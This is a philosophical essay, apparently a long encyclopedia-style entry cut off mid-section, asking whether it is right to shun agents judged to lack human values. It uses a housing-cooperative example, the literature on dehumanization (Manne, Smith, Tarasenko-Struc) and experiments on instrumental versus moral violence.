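# Whether it is right to shun agents judged to lack human values

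## The question, the agents it concerns and the forms of shunning

Shunning means deliberately avoiding an agent or refusing to deal with it. Families, congregations and villages have shunned apostates, strikebreakers, informers and many others, and some religious groups keep formal rules for shunning. Usually the complaint concerns something the target did. Sometimes, though, people judge that an agent does not share the values that make living together possible, and they may call the agent "not human". Moral philosophers can ask what that judgment means, how often it is true, whether its truth would reduce what anyone owes the agent, and which kinds of avoidance or exclusion it could justify.

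Suppose a housing cooperative of thirty flats, with a shared kitchen and an elected treasurer, must decide what to do about three of its members.

Ada despises the man in the next flat. She plays recordings through the wall at night, pours bleach into his window boxes and tells his visitors lies about him. She is helpful and rather funny with everyone else.

Ben has no enemies in the building. He took a diabetic member's insulin out of the shared fridge to make room for beer, and he left a bath running until the ceiling below came down. When people explain the damage, he understands the explanation but seems to find it irrelevant. Other people's interests never occur to him as reasons to act or not to act.

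Cy harms nobody. He pays his charges early, cleans the stairs when it is his turn and follows every other rule. He spends his days on a project that no one has managed to understand. He collects rainwater in jars, labels each jar with a number that is not a date, and turns down friendship, money and holidays because they would take time from the jars.

At a general meeting, someone says that none of the three has human values and that the cooperative should have nothing more to do with them. The proposal is muddled, because Ada, Ben and Cy have little in common and "nothing more to do with" could mean anything from not sitting with Cy at supper to changing the locks on his flat.

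### Agents, patients, status and persons

An agent is anything that acts for ends of its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them. Tom Regan, the American philosopher of animal rights, describes this ability in a passage that follows the *Introduction to Part One* in an anthology on animal ethics. He says moral agents can use impartial principles to decide what they ought to do, and can then freely do it or fail to do it. This matters for Ada because someone who sees what morality requires and does the opposite is still a moral agent, and Regan thinks it fair, in ordinary circumstances, to hold such people to account.

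A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Infants are the standard example. An infant cannot form or apply moral principles, so on Regan's account nothing it does is right or wrong. Yet anyone who beats a child wrongs the child. Regan also allows that such patients may cause suffering or even death, and that moral agents may have to use force to stop them, even though the patients have done nothing wrong. Whether others may restrain someone is therefore a separate question from whether they may blame him.

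Regan used "patient" only for beings that are not also moral agents. The encyclopedia article *Moral patienthood* records a broader usage, in which every moral agent is also a patient. The broader usage suits the cooperative better, since Ada's neighbour could wrong Ada just as she wrongs him.

It is harder to say whether anything can be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Corporations are one candidate. Some philosophers hold that a company can have moral obligations and still lack the vulnerability that would make it a person with rights. Others argue that companies are moral patients on a par with people.

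By the usual test, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, in *Moral Status*, divide the test into two conditions: moral agents have obligations about how they treat the being, and they have those obligations for its sake. A vandal who wrecks a car wrongs the owner, not the car. Christine Korsgaard makes the same point about animals in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*. If a dog's pain matters only because it distresses the owner, the dog has no moral standing, her term for moral status.

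Some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees, with full moral status at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes full status as mainly a very stringent presumption against interfering with a being, including by killing it, experimenting on it or directly causing it to suffer. Some accounts add strong reasons to aid the being and to treat it fairly. The presumption can be overridden in rare cases, such as when a very large number of lives are at stake, but even then there is reason to regret the interference.

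The encyclopedia also distinguishes what people owe a being because of its status from what they owe it because of a special relationship. A parent has one reason not to kill a child that every moral agent shares, and another that comes from being the parent. Ada has both kinds of claim on the cooperative. She has a vote and a lease because she is a member, and would lose both if she were expelled. She also has a claim not to be beaten up, which she would have even if she had never joined. Whether anything she did could weaken that claim is a separate and much more serious question.

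"Person" is the most troublesome of these words. A person is a being owed the respect due to someone with a point of view and a life to lead, and in this sense the word does not mean "member of the human species". Sapontzis (1981), in *A Critique of Personhood*, complained that ordinary speech confuses two concepts. One describes a kind of thing, which in everyday talk just means human beings, and the other assigns the status of a being with rights. When prison reformers say that prisoners are still human beings, they mean that others must treat prisoners with respect, not that prisoners belong to the human species.

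Philosophers who want to connect the descriptive sense of "person" to moral status look for some trait that persons have. DeGrazia and Millum propose narrative identity, which is a fairly complex understanding of oneself as lasting through time and having an implicit life story. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, listed five traits (consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication on indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness) and thought that consciousness and reasoning might be enough. A newborn has no life story that it could understand, so DeGrazia and Millum deny that it is a person, but they insist that it has moral status because it can feel. Other writers use "moral person" for any being with full moral status, and most people would put newborns in that group. An infant is therefore a moral patient and has moral status, but it is not a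 moral agent, and whether it is a person depends on the account.

Ada, Ben and Cy all reason, talk and have lives they could recount, so they pass DeGrazia and Millum's test and Warren's too. Neither test includes having a conscience, but other philosophers come closer to requiring one. According to the encyclopedia, Joel Feinberg included the capacity to take on duties and responsibilities in a longer list of what gives a being full status. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) reads Kant as reserving the right to respect for moral agents, a restriction that Regan rejects. So a definition alone can't settle whether a gap in someone's values affects what others owe that person.

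### Three senses of "lacking human values"

The speaker at the meeting might have meant any of three kinds of agent. A morally incapable agent cannot respond to moral reasons. An agent that rejects others' claims could respond to moral reasons but refuses to give others any weight. An agent with different aims wants unfamiliar things but respects the limits that others set.

Cy is the clearest case of the three. However odd the jars are, he can tell which rules the other members rely on, and he follows them. If he lacks human values, it is only in the sense that he has different aims.

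Ada is an imperfect example of rejecting others' claims. She gives her neighbour's interests no weight, or negative weight, since she wants him to be miserable. But her conduct towards everyone else shows that she can give people's interests weight and ordinarily does. Because she rejects only one man's claims, it is probably an exaggeration to say without qualification that she lacks human values, unless her contempt spreads to other people.

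Ben may be unable to respond to moral reasons, as some writers believe people with psychopathy are. Psychopathy is a contested clinical construct marked by callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial conduct. Or Ben may have been able to see that the insulin mattered but never bothered to consider it. He would have put the beer in the fridge in either case, so the members cannot tell from what he did which explanation is right.

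A finer classification helps with both of them. In *Immorality* (1984), the philosopher Ronald Milo distinguished six kinds of wrongdoing according to whether the agent believes the act is wrong and whether the fault lies in bad preferences, poor self-control or a lack of concern for others. A former student sets out the six kinds in a blog post, *The Immorality of Eating Meat* (2004).

If Ada knows that tormenting her neighbour is wrong but does it because she values his misery more than avoiding wrongdoing, Milo would call it preferential wickedness. If she is convinced that he deserves it, she shows perverse wickedness. Ben's fault is a lack of concern. He is amoral if that lack keeps him from making any moral judgment, and morally indifferent if he correctly judges the act wrong but does not care. Moral negligence and moral weakness, which involve poor self-control, would describe a member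 who loses his temper at a meeting and regrets it afterwards, but nobody would say that he lacked human values.

But all six types in Milo's scheme are kinds of immorality. If Regan is right that a being without moral agency cannot do wrong, then a Ben who is incapable of responding to moral reasons falls outside the scheme. On this view, only the amoral man does wrong, although he and the incapable man may look exactly alike to an observer.

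An argument can go wrong by switching between these senses of "lacking human values". Suppose someone argues that nobody can fairly blame an agent that lacks human values, that Ada lacks human values, and that nobody can therefore fairly blame Ada. The first premise is somewhat plausible if lacking human values means moral incapacity, but the second is somewhat plausible only if it means that Ada rejects another person's claims. Someone might also argue that agents that lack human values are dangerous to live with, and that Cy lacks human values and so is dangerous to live with. The general premise is believable when we think of people who give others no weight, but Cy gives others a lot of weight.

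Warren found the same fault in a traditional argument against abortion, which relies on both a biological and a moral sense of "human". Her diagnosis also applies here, because if the phrase keeps one meaning throughout, one of the premises assumes what is in dispute, and if its meaning shifts between premises, the conclusion does not follow. Someone might still reach the same verdict on Ada, Ben and Cy, but would need separate arguments for it.

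Even once the sense of "lacks human values" is fixed, a moral principle is needed to get from the description "Ben cannot respond to moral reasons" to the judgment "The members may put Ben out." Sapontzis argued that no rule of logic or language supplies such a principle. Some philosophers think that descriptions can entail evaluations, but Sapontzis replied that their most plausible examples come from games and from institutions such as promising, and that the rules of promising are themselves moral principles.

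### The forms of exclusion, from mildest to most severe

Robertson et al. (2014), who study how people choose social partners, describe exclusion as running from subtle avoidance to outright expulsion. Legal history extends the range further. In rough order of severity, the cooperative could consider:

1. Private avoidance: one member stops sitting with Ada at supper.
2. Warning others: that member tells a new tenant what Ada is like.
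3. Refusing trade or office: people will not lend Ben their tools or elect him treasurer.
4. Collective ostracism: the whole building agrees not to speak to Ada, and puts pressure on anyone who does.
5. Expulsion or confinement: Ada loses her flat, or a court locks her up.
6. Loss of legal protection: anyone may rob or injure Ada, and she has no remedy.

Total exclusion means refusing an agent's company and also removing it from the protection of a community's rules. Only the loss of legal protection goes this far. Medieval outlawry was the plainest example, since anyone could kill an outlaw without being punished.

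The ranking is rough because severity depends on circumstances. Japanese villages of the Edo period (1603–1868) treated cutting ties as a harsher penalty than a fine but a milder one than expulsion. But a family that cannot farm without its neighbours' help may suffer more from their silence than a tenant in a city with plenty of other flats suffers from an eviction notice.

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), allowed mild forms of shunning even against someone who has wronged nobody. We may avoid a person whose company we dislike, "though not to parade the avoidance". We may warn others about him, and may have a duty to, if we think his example or conversation will harm them. We may also favour others over him when giving optional help, except help that would improve him. Mill's condition was that the person suffer these losses only as a natural result of others using their freedom,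 and never because someone set out to punish him.

Mill treated injury to others differently. He thought society may use public opinion to punish conduct that hurts people or shows too little consideration for them, even when it violates no right, and may use the law to punish violations of rights. The dispositions he called moral vices include malice, which describes Ada, and the egotism that "thinks self and its concerns more important than everything else", which nearly describes Ben. On this view, Cy can lose company and favours but nothing more, while Ada and Ben are open to punishment. However, Mill was writing about adults of ordinary understanding, and Ben might not be one if he cannot respond to moral reasons.

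The purpose is often unclear from the act alone. A member who gets up when Ada sits down may want a quiet meal or may want Ada to feel insulted. Messina's *Everyday Punishment* reviews the work of the philosopher Linda Radzik, who counts rebukes, shaming, boycotts and public acts of dissociation as informal social punishment. Radzik sets aside formal sanctions such as firing and suspension as needing their own treatment, though they often follow soon after an informal campaign.

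Psychologists have some evidence that people reject partners and punish them on different grounds. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier experiments in which rejection depended more on what the wrongdoer intended, and punishment more on what happened. Shared group membership affected punishment but not rejection, and children took account of intentions at a younger age when rejecting partners than when punishing them. If the members of the cooperative are like the people in those experiments, Ada will lose supper invitations because of her malice, even in weeks when she does little damage, and Ben will be fined for the collapsed ceiling. This would not show whether the members are right to react that way.

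Each step in the list needs its own justification, because each takes away something that the previous step did not. A member who finds Cy's company dull has reason enough to eat elsewhere. A member who warns others about Cy must say something that is true and that they have an interest in knowing. To keep Ben from the treasurer's post, the members would need to connect his defect with handling money. Collective ostracism deprives Ada of the company of people who had no quarrel with her, so its organisers must justify pressuring her friends as well as isolating her. Expulsion and confinement add force, which someone must have the authority to use. Removing legal protection would need a different kind of argument, because the members could accept every reason for putting Ada out of the building and still hold that a stranger who hit her in the street had wronged her.

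## Hostile and indifferent ways of failing to treat others as persons

Ada thinks about her neighbour constantly, while Ben never thinks about the people he harms. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson explained why that difference matters in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). He pointed out that we react largely to the goodwill, ill will or disregard behind what other people do, and only partly to the damage.

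Suppose three members of the cooperative each ruin a box of insulin. One drops it while trying to rescue it from a leaking freezer. Ada throws it out because she wants its owner to fall ill. Ben throws it out because he wants the shelf space. In each case, the owner needs a new box. She will probably forgive the clumsy rescuer immediately, but she will resent Ada for wanting her to fall ill and Ben for not caring whether she fell ill. Strawson called responses such as resentment and gratitude "reactive attitudes".

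A hostile failure is treating someone badly because of who they are or what they have done, as an enemy, rival or offender. An indifferent failure is treating someone as though their interests and point of view did not count, without wishing them ill. A rough test for telling them apart is whether the act would still have a point if the victim could no longer mind it. Ada, who plays recordings to upset her neighbour, is hostile, because she would have to find another method if the neighbour went deaf. Ben, who throws out someone's insulin to clear a shelf, is indifferent, because he would have done the same if the owner had moved out last year and left it behind.

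An indifferent agent may still know a great deal about other people's minds. If Ben hid the empty box so that nobody would complain, he would be predicting the owner's anger and planning around it as he might plan around the weather, without ever treating it as a reason to leave the insulin alone. Most theft and fraud is like this. Absent-mindedness is different, because a member who forgets the insulin on a warm counter and is appalled afterwards plainly does give the owner's interests weight.

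The phrase "failing to treat someone as a person" also covers both failing to notice that someone is a person and noticing but refusing them the respect due to a person. Ada does notice, since she chooses her recordings for their effect on a man with nerves, memories and opinions about music. It is less clear what Ben notices. People who explain cruelty by saying that the cruel "don't see their victims as human" assume that cases like Ada's are really failures to notice, an assumption that has been heavily criticized.

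### Manne's argument that cruelty often presupposes recognition

In *Humanism*, Manne (2016) attacks a set of claims grouped under that name. Humanists hold that people can see others as fellow human beings, in a sense richer than species membership, and that doing so strongly disposes them to treat those others humanely. So the worst mistreatment, on this view, usually depends on a failure to see the victims that way. Humanists add that oppressed groups make progress once others see their humanity, and that making it visible should be a pressing political goal. A favourite humanist example is George Orwell's story of declining to shoot a Fascist soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers. Orwell thought a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature.

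Manne's argument can be set out in five premises:

1. To see someone as a fellow human being is to credit her with reason, choice, emotion, values and a capacity for human relationships.
2. Those capacities make her a possible friend or spouse, and they equally make her a possible rival, traitor or usurper.
3. Only a being credited with those capacities can sensibly be cast in such hostile roles. A dog can be disobedient, but nobody calls it an insurgent.
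4. Each role brings a motive with it: to destroy the enemy, defeat the rival or punish the traitor.
5. These motives can outweigh, or perhaps cancel, the sympathy that comes from seeing a fellow human being.

If the premises are true, much cruelty depends on the perpetrator already seeing the victim as human, and pointing out the victim's humanity will not stop it. Orwell's soldier fits this account too. Manne suggests that the trousers made him ridiculous, so he briefly stopped looking like an enemy.

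The argument depends most on the third premise, in which the word "sensibly" is ambiguous. Manne mentions Captain Ahab, who pursues a whale as if it had wronged him, and leaves open whether such hatred is unintelligible or merely unreasonable. If it is merely unreasonable, then people can feel betrayed by things they do not take to be human, and hatred is only evidence that the hater recognises a person. Such evidence may be enough to support Manne's conclusion, which is about what is often the case. Manne allows that some cruelty comes from a failure to see the victim as human.

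Manne's main example is Elliot Rodger, who committed a massacre in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 after announcing that he would take revenge on the women of a sorority who had ignored him. Rodger credited these women with preferences, the capacity for love and the power to withhold it. Partway through a video, he switched from talking about them to addressing them. Manne thinks he hated them for using capacities he knew they had.

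Insults support the same conclusion. In 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, called a group of Black protesters animals. The word could degrade them only because they understood it and had a higher standing, as humans, than animals do.

Ada fits Manne's account almost perfectly. She would be baffled by a leaflet explaining that the man next door has feelings.

### Whether someone can see a victim as human and not human

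Manne's opponents can point out that killers have called their victims rats, lice and cockroaches, and that some seem to have meant it. Yet the same killers also accuse, humiliate and punish their victims, which people do not do to lice. Philosophers call this the paradox of dehumanization.

David Livingstone Smith, one of Manne's main targets, holds that dehumanizers believe their victims are both subhuman and human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), he thinks dehumanizers believe their victims have a subhuman essence, which is inherited, permanent and all-or-nothing. But because the victims look human, the dehumanizers cannot help believing that they are human too. The contradiction between these beliefs makes the victims seem uncanny.

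Manne doubts that this fits the worst cases. In 1942 the Soviet writer Ilya Ehrenburg wrote a pamphlet, distributed to more than a million soldiers, that began by declaring that Germans were not human beings. The army's political department expected soldiers who truly hated the enemy to be too repelled to touch German women. But when the Red Army reached Germany, its soldiers raped at least two million of them. Manne argues that mass rape in war is typically vindictive and triumphant, which suggests that the men who commit it are punishing people. The assaults would be harder to explain if the soldiers had found their victims uncanny and revolting.

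Other philosophers avoid the contradiction by distinguishing two senses of "human". According to the encyclopedia, Johannes Steizinger found that some Nazi ideologues counted Jewish people as human in a biological sense but not in a metaphysical one. Ben Phillips's experiments suggest that ordinary speakers also have two such concepts.

In *Humanism*, a reply to Manne's paper of the same main title, Tarasenko-Struc argues that the paradox is less puzzling than it looks. Seeing something in one way does not generally prevent people from seeing it in another. Parents can see a grown daughter as both an adult and a child. People also sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. A chain-smoker may know that the habit will kill him and still feel sure that he'll be one of the lucky ones. People can also deny someone's humanity only in part. Slaveholders in the American South relied on the people they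 enslaved to follow complicated instructions, but also regarded them as lacking human-level intelligence and self-control.

Tarasenko-Struc then returns to Rodger, whose memoir describes women as beasts who cannot reason or have morals. Manne could answer that this was verbal abuse, or a fantasy that soothed him. Tarasenko-Struc replies that such fantasies can damage a person's view of other minds, because someone who doesn't want to see them will look less carefully. A killer in the Rwandan genocide also recalled that he and his companions had stopped seeing Tutsis as people with thoughts and feelings like their own. His testimony is striking, but he was accounting for murders he had already committed, and believing that he hadn't seen his victims as people is easier to live with than admitting that he had.

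So people can hold both attitudes, and some perpetrators probably have. The harder problem for Smith is that a theory that attributes two contradictory beliefs to perpetrators can explain almost anything. It can explain humiliation by the belief that the victims are human and extermination by the belief that they are vermin. To do more than redescribe what perpetrators did, the theory has to specify when each belief guides their actions.

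The disagreement about whether recognition leads to kindness is also smaller than it appears. Tarasenko-Struc defends a modest claim that seeing someone as human to any degree gives a person some disposition to treat her humanely, which stronger motives may block. Manne already grants that recognition tends to produce humane conduct when all else is equal, and says only that it often is very unequal. Tarasenko-Struc also offers a stronger claim, that anyone who *fully* sees another's humanity will be robustly disposed to treat her well. If a cruel act is enough to show that the agent did not fully see the other person's humanity, this stronger claim cannot be false and explains nothing.

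To avoid that trap, a humanist needs an account of seeing someone as human that does not already include treating her decently. Tarasenko-Struc draws on readings of Wittgenstein to propose that seeing someone as human mainly means being emotionally open to her point of view. When a stranger looks at us, we normally find it hard to treat the look as neutral information. We feel that what she thinks of us bears on how we should feel about ourselves, even if we then dismiss it.

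But the openness this account describes may include resentment as well as sympathy. Ada is so open to her neighbour in this way that one contemptuous glance from him can ruin her morning. Ben could meet the same glance and wonder only whether the man was going to move. If Tarasenko-Struc's account is right, the hostile agent clearly sees a person, and the indifferent agent comes closest to not seeing one.

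Ng (2021), in *Humanism*, a third paper with that main title, objects to Manne on different grounds. Ng draws on Karl Marx and on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism. In their tradition people have to struggle for recognition, so Ng thinks Manne has attacked an unreasonably thin version of humanism. She also argues that Manne describes conduct without being able to say what is wrong with it. If men and women are only competing for position, one side's victory is no more just than the other's. To call a hierarchy oppressive, Ng argues, we need some idea of a flourishing human life that the hierarchy prevents people from leading.

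Ng is right that describing motives is not yet criticizing them, but this does not undermine Manne's account of the motives. Ng's own concept of dehumanization concerns what happens to the victims, whose human capacities and activities others systematically thwart, so it does not depend on what the perpetrator thinks or feels. On this concept, a colonial official who loathes the colonised and one who never thinks about them may both dehumanize them. This usefully corrects Smith's account, which Ng complains considers only the psychology of the people doing the dehumanizing, but it does not explain how Ada differs from Ben.

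### Experiments on harming for gain and harming as punishment

If hostile and indifferent failures have different psychological sources, denying a victim's mind should make some kinds of harm easier and leave others unaffected. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested this in five online experiments with American participants. They called harm "instrumental" when the perpetrator does not especially want to hurt the victim but does so to get something else, and "moral" when the perpetrator thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the victim deserves it.

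They measured dehumanization narrowly, by asking how much the victims could plan, form intentions, and feel pain, love, and hate. They chose this approach because questions about whether someone is savage or disgusting measure dislike as well as any denial of humanity.

For the first two experiments, the table gives correlations between how much mind people attributed to the victims and how much they approved of the harm, so a negative figure means that people who saw less mind tended to approve more. For the other three, it gives average ratings.

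| Experiment | People | What they judged | Harm for gain | Harm as deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | Approval of sweatshop goods and animal experiments, or of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 101 | Approval of drone strikes that kill Iraqi civilians, or that kill Islamic State terrorists | −0.34 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| 3 | 363 | Willingness, from 1 to 7, to break a stranger's thumb | 4.64 for a bare "man", 3.90 for a described "John" | 4.04 for the "man", 4.13 for "John" |
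| 4 | 352 | Mind credited to a stranger, from 1 to 5 | 3.91 after imagining harm, 4.46 without | 3.98 after imagining harm, 3.78 without |
| 5 | 362 | The same, for a sleeping stranger | 2.99 after imagining harm, 2.85 without | 3.60 after imagining harm, 2.98 without |

The third experiment tested whether dehumanizing a victim makes people more willing to hurt him. Participants imagined that they could break a stranger's thumb anonymously. Some would receive two million dollars for doing so, and others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was described only as "a man" in half the cases, and in the rest as John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Leaving out those details made people more willing to hurt him for the money, by about a third of a standard deviation, but made no detectable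 difference to their willingness to hurt him for his crimes.

In the fourth experiment, Rai and colleagues reversed the order. Participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for ten dollars or because he was evil and enjoyed making others suffer. Those who imagined doing it for ten dollars then credited him with less of a mind than people who had imagined no harm, a large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, but those who imagined punishing him did not. When the stranger was asleep, and so seemed to have less going on in his mind to begin with, imagining punishment led people to credit him with more mind, by a similar margin. People who want to punish someone seem to need him to have a mind that can experience the punishment.

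This is roughly what Smith's theory was missing. People play down a victim's mind when it stands in the way of something they want, and they acknowledge it, or even exaggerate it, when they want the victim to suffer for a reason.

The evidence for the main claim, that gain and punishment differ, has weaknesses. In the third experiment, the statistical test of that difference fell short of the usual threshold (P = 0.086), and finding an effect in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ. The victims in the first experiment were laboratory animals, which are an odd choice for studying dehumanization. The fourth and fifth experiments did find clear differences, but they measured how people thought about a victim after imagining harm, not how willing they were to cause it.

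Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, reran one finding from each of 26 papers, including *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. The rerun of that paper's finding succeeded, according to FORRT's entry of the same title in an online atlas of replications.

The replication almost certainly covered the money half of the third experiment. The original finding rested on 182 people, half of the experiment's 363, and the replication used 855. Holzmeister and colleagues chose sample sizes to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original, which for the money result requires roughly 850 people. The paper's larger effects would have needed only a couple of hundred. So the replication supports the claim that people more readily hurt a faceless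 man for money, but it did not test the more surprising claim that facelessness makes no difference to punishment.

Some evidence seems to contradict that second claim. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) found that people who dehumanized offenders recommended harsher and longer sentences, regardless of the crime or how outraged they were. The conflict may come from how dehumanization was measured. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) re-examined the finding that people punish criminals more severely when they see them as lacking traits such as refinement, rationality and morality. Across six preregistered studies, it obtained a similar result at first, but concluded that the real predictor was how many bad traits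 people attributed to the criminal. Someone who calls a burglar coarse and immoral is expressing dislike, which doesn't imply that the burglar has no inner life.

Critics objected that Rai and colleagues' definition of dehumanization was too narrow to capture the broader kinds that might contribute to moral violence. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defended the narrowness as a strength in *Reply to Fincher et al*. They are right when the aim is to distinguish Ada from Ben, because a broad measure would give both high scores.

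This evidence comes from participants who answered questions on a website for 25 cents, not from observing people commit atrocities. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes that little empirical evidence links dehumanization to mass killing. Still, Rai and colleagues plausibly suggest that the main effect of the Nazi comparison of Jewish people to rats may have been to weaken the German public's sympathy rather than to fuel the officials' hatred. If so, a persecution can rely on both the hostility of the people who carry it out and the indifference of those who let them.

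### An agent who cannot see persons at all

So far, Ben could have considered the insulin's owner but didn't bother. Now suppose he is unable to consider the owner. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that psychopaths lack the full concept of a person, and so cannot intend to harm someone as a person.

The underlying thought is that people can intend an act only under descriptions they understand. A toddler who tears up a will may be angry and enjoy tearing it, but she cannot be trying to disinherit her uncle, because she does not know what inheriting is. Likewise, if Ben does not understand what it is to be someone with a point of view and a life to lead, he can intend to stop a noise, get money or even cause a scream, but he cannot intend to damage a life *as* someone's life. If resentment is a response to ill will towards a person, the people he hurts have less to resent than they suppose.

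This argument and Manne's both rest on the idea that an attitude can require a concept. Manne reasons that haters must have the concept of a person, since they hate their victims as traitors and rivals. By the same reasoning, an agent without the concept cannot hate in that way. If Ben is incapable of having the concept, he could break his neighbour's jaw and it would still not be a hostile failure in the full sense. Ada understands more than Ben, so she is capable of something worse.

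But ill will probably does not require so much understanding. A man who deceives his victims, enjoys their fear and chooses the ones who will not be believed has some grasp of what they are, even if he has no idea why their lives matter. Intending someone to suffer is bad enough to count as ill will, even without a theory of persons. The argument therefore works much better against the charge of hatred, or of contempt for someone's dignity, than against the charge of wanting to cause pain. It also depends on a disputable factual claim about what people with psychopathy understand.

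Indifference needs separate treatment because Strawson's list included disregard as well as ill will. To disregard a claim is to leave it out when one could have considered it. A fox in a henhouse gives no weight to the hens' interests, but nobody thinks it is disregarding them. If Ben could have considered the diabetic member's need for insulin and didn't, he wronged her. If her need could never have become a reason for him, one could still call his indifference the purest form of disregard and say that she has every reason to resent it, but by this definition he didn't disregard her need. Regan's verdict on beings without moral agency then applies, and Ben is a danger to her, as a gas leak would be, but has not wronged her.

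She has still lost her insulin, and other people still owe her protection. If the members know what Ben is like and leave her medicine where he can reach it, they wrong her even if he does not. The danger is the same whichever Ben they have, so they can put a lock on the fridge without first settling which one he is.

### Whether hostility or indifference is worse

If the harm is the same, hostility is worse than indifference. Suppose Ada throws out someone's insulin to make them ill, and Ben, a capable agent, throws it out to free up shelf space. Ada counts the owner's illness as a reason to do it, while Ben treats it as irrelevant, so Ada's attitude is further from a decent one.

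Being recognised as a person is valuable mainly because of what usually comes with it, such as being listened to and being spared. Ada gives the man next door none of this, and her vivid sense of what he minds makes her especially effective at tormenting him. Some people feel that indifference is the deeper insult, because he at least matters to Ada, but it is hard to see what good mattering to her does him.

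The result is different when we compare their whole characters. Ada is malicious towards only one person. If anyone else in the building collapsed on the stairs, she would call an ambulance and probably sit with them until it came. Ben would step over any of them, and he would harm a great many people in the thirty flats whenever it was convenient. A new tenant who knew only these facts should therefore prefer Ada as a neighbour.

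The members' options also differ. Ada's grievance, real or imagined, might end if the neighbour apologises, moves away, or turns out not to have said what she thinks he said. Ben has no grievance to resolve. But a lock would stop him, because he wants shelf space and will find it elsewhere, whereas Ada wants the harm itself and will look for another way to cause it.

So a hostile act is worse than an indifferent one, but an indifferent person is often more dangerous to those nearby. Anyone deciding how strongly to condemn Ada and Ben should look mainly at the quality of their wills, while someone deciding where to keep the insulin should look at how many people each of them threatens and how easily the members can stop it. Anyone who used a single ranking for both decisions would get one of them wrong. And if Ben turns out to be incapable of responding to moral reasons, we can no longer compare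 the two wrongs, only the dangers.

### The same two failures among people who shun

The members of the housing cooperative who want to avoid Ada, Ben and Cy can themselves fail in either of these ways. The psychologists Waytz and Schroeder distinguish dehumanization by commission from dehumanization by omission. A member who calls Ben an animal to his face is an example of the first. The second happens when members spend an hour discussing whether to clear Cy's jars out of the cellar, with Cy in the room, and nobody thinks to ask him.

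We can again ask whether the shunning would lose its point if its target didn't notice. When the members who have stopped speaking to Ada check that she has noticed, their silence is addressed to her. They may be treating her unjustly, but they still see her as a person. If the people who ignore Cy would act exactly the same way whether or not he felt it, they may no longer see him as a person.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth wrote about this second condition in a 2001 paper on invisibility. As Tarasenko-Struc summarises his view, recognising a person is a kind of "evaluative perception" that involves, from the start, showing her concern and respect, and dehumanization occurs when something blocks or corrupts that capacity. On this account, the members can see Cy well enough to walk round him on the stairs and still fail to recognise him as a person. The account doesn't require them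 to believe that Cy is subhuman, and every one of them would readily say he is a person if asked.

Honneth's view fits indifferent shunning better than hostile shunning. If recognition always brings respect, then Ada does not recognise her neighbour. It seems better to say that she recognises him but withholds respect, which is the most natural description of what she is doing, and to keep "invisible" for people in Cy's position.

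Keeping one's distance is not in itself either kind of failure. Strawson allowed that people sometimes need a refuge from the strain of involvement with others, and Manne adds that a surgeon may have to view a patient as a mere body during an operation. Someone may likewise adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude towards Ben just until the fridge is locked, regarding him as a thing to manage, treat or avoid. Keeping a distance becomes a failure if Ben's interests would not count even when something important to him was at stake. A member who never speaks to Ben but would knock on his door if there were smoke in the corridor still takes his interests into account.

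Those who shun Ben risk copying him. Suppose they cut off the heating to his flat to get him to leave, and none of them wonders whether he is cold. They have then treated Ben roughly as he treated the owner of the insulin, but without his possible excuse that he may be incapable of knowing better. Calling him "not human" makes this easier if they come to believe it, because the experiments suggest that people are more willing to hurt someone for their own advantage when they see the victim as less of a person.

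Reminding the members that Ben is a human being might therefore do some good if they are acting out of convenience. It would probably do nothing for the neighbour who wants Ada driven out in tears, because he already knows she is human, and his wish to make her suffer depends on it. To change his mind, someone would have to show him that she did not deserve to suffer, or that it was not his place to punish her.

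## What people mean when they say someone is not truly human

The neighbour who wants Ada driven out may agree that she is a human being but say that she isn't *really* human. These two claims can be consistent if "human" has two meanings.

In 1993 a mob in the Romanian village of Hadareni burned thirteen houses and killed three Roma. One of the attackers, Maria, told a reporter that it would have been better to burn "more of the people". She denied being guilty of murder, saying that "Gypsies are not really people" and that they were criminals who were always killing each other. Phillips, in *‘They’re Not True Humans’* (2022), uses the interview to introduce a theory according to which Maria had two different ideas in mind.

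The word "human" can mean a member of the species *Homo sapiens* or, in a moral sense that Phillips calls "normative", anyone with a deep commitment to doing the right thing. On this reading, Maria never doubted that her victims belonged to the species, but she thought they lacked that commitment. People also use the moral sense in praise and slogans. Mourners called Nelson Mandela a "true human" in an online condolence book, and a T-shirt for vegans reads "Real humans don't kill non-humans."

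### Jim and Xanthon

Phillips borrowed the idea from research on words such as "scientist". Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013) described George, who runs experiments for a company but only wants his pay and doesn't care what the experiments reveal. People tended to agree that George is a scientist in one sense but ultimately not a scientist. They also tended to agree that Gerry, who has no scientific training but is devoted to revising his beliefs in light of the evidence, is a true scientist after all. People were much less willing to recognize two such senses of a word like "mechanic".

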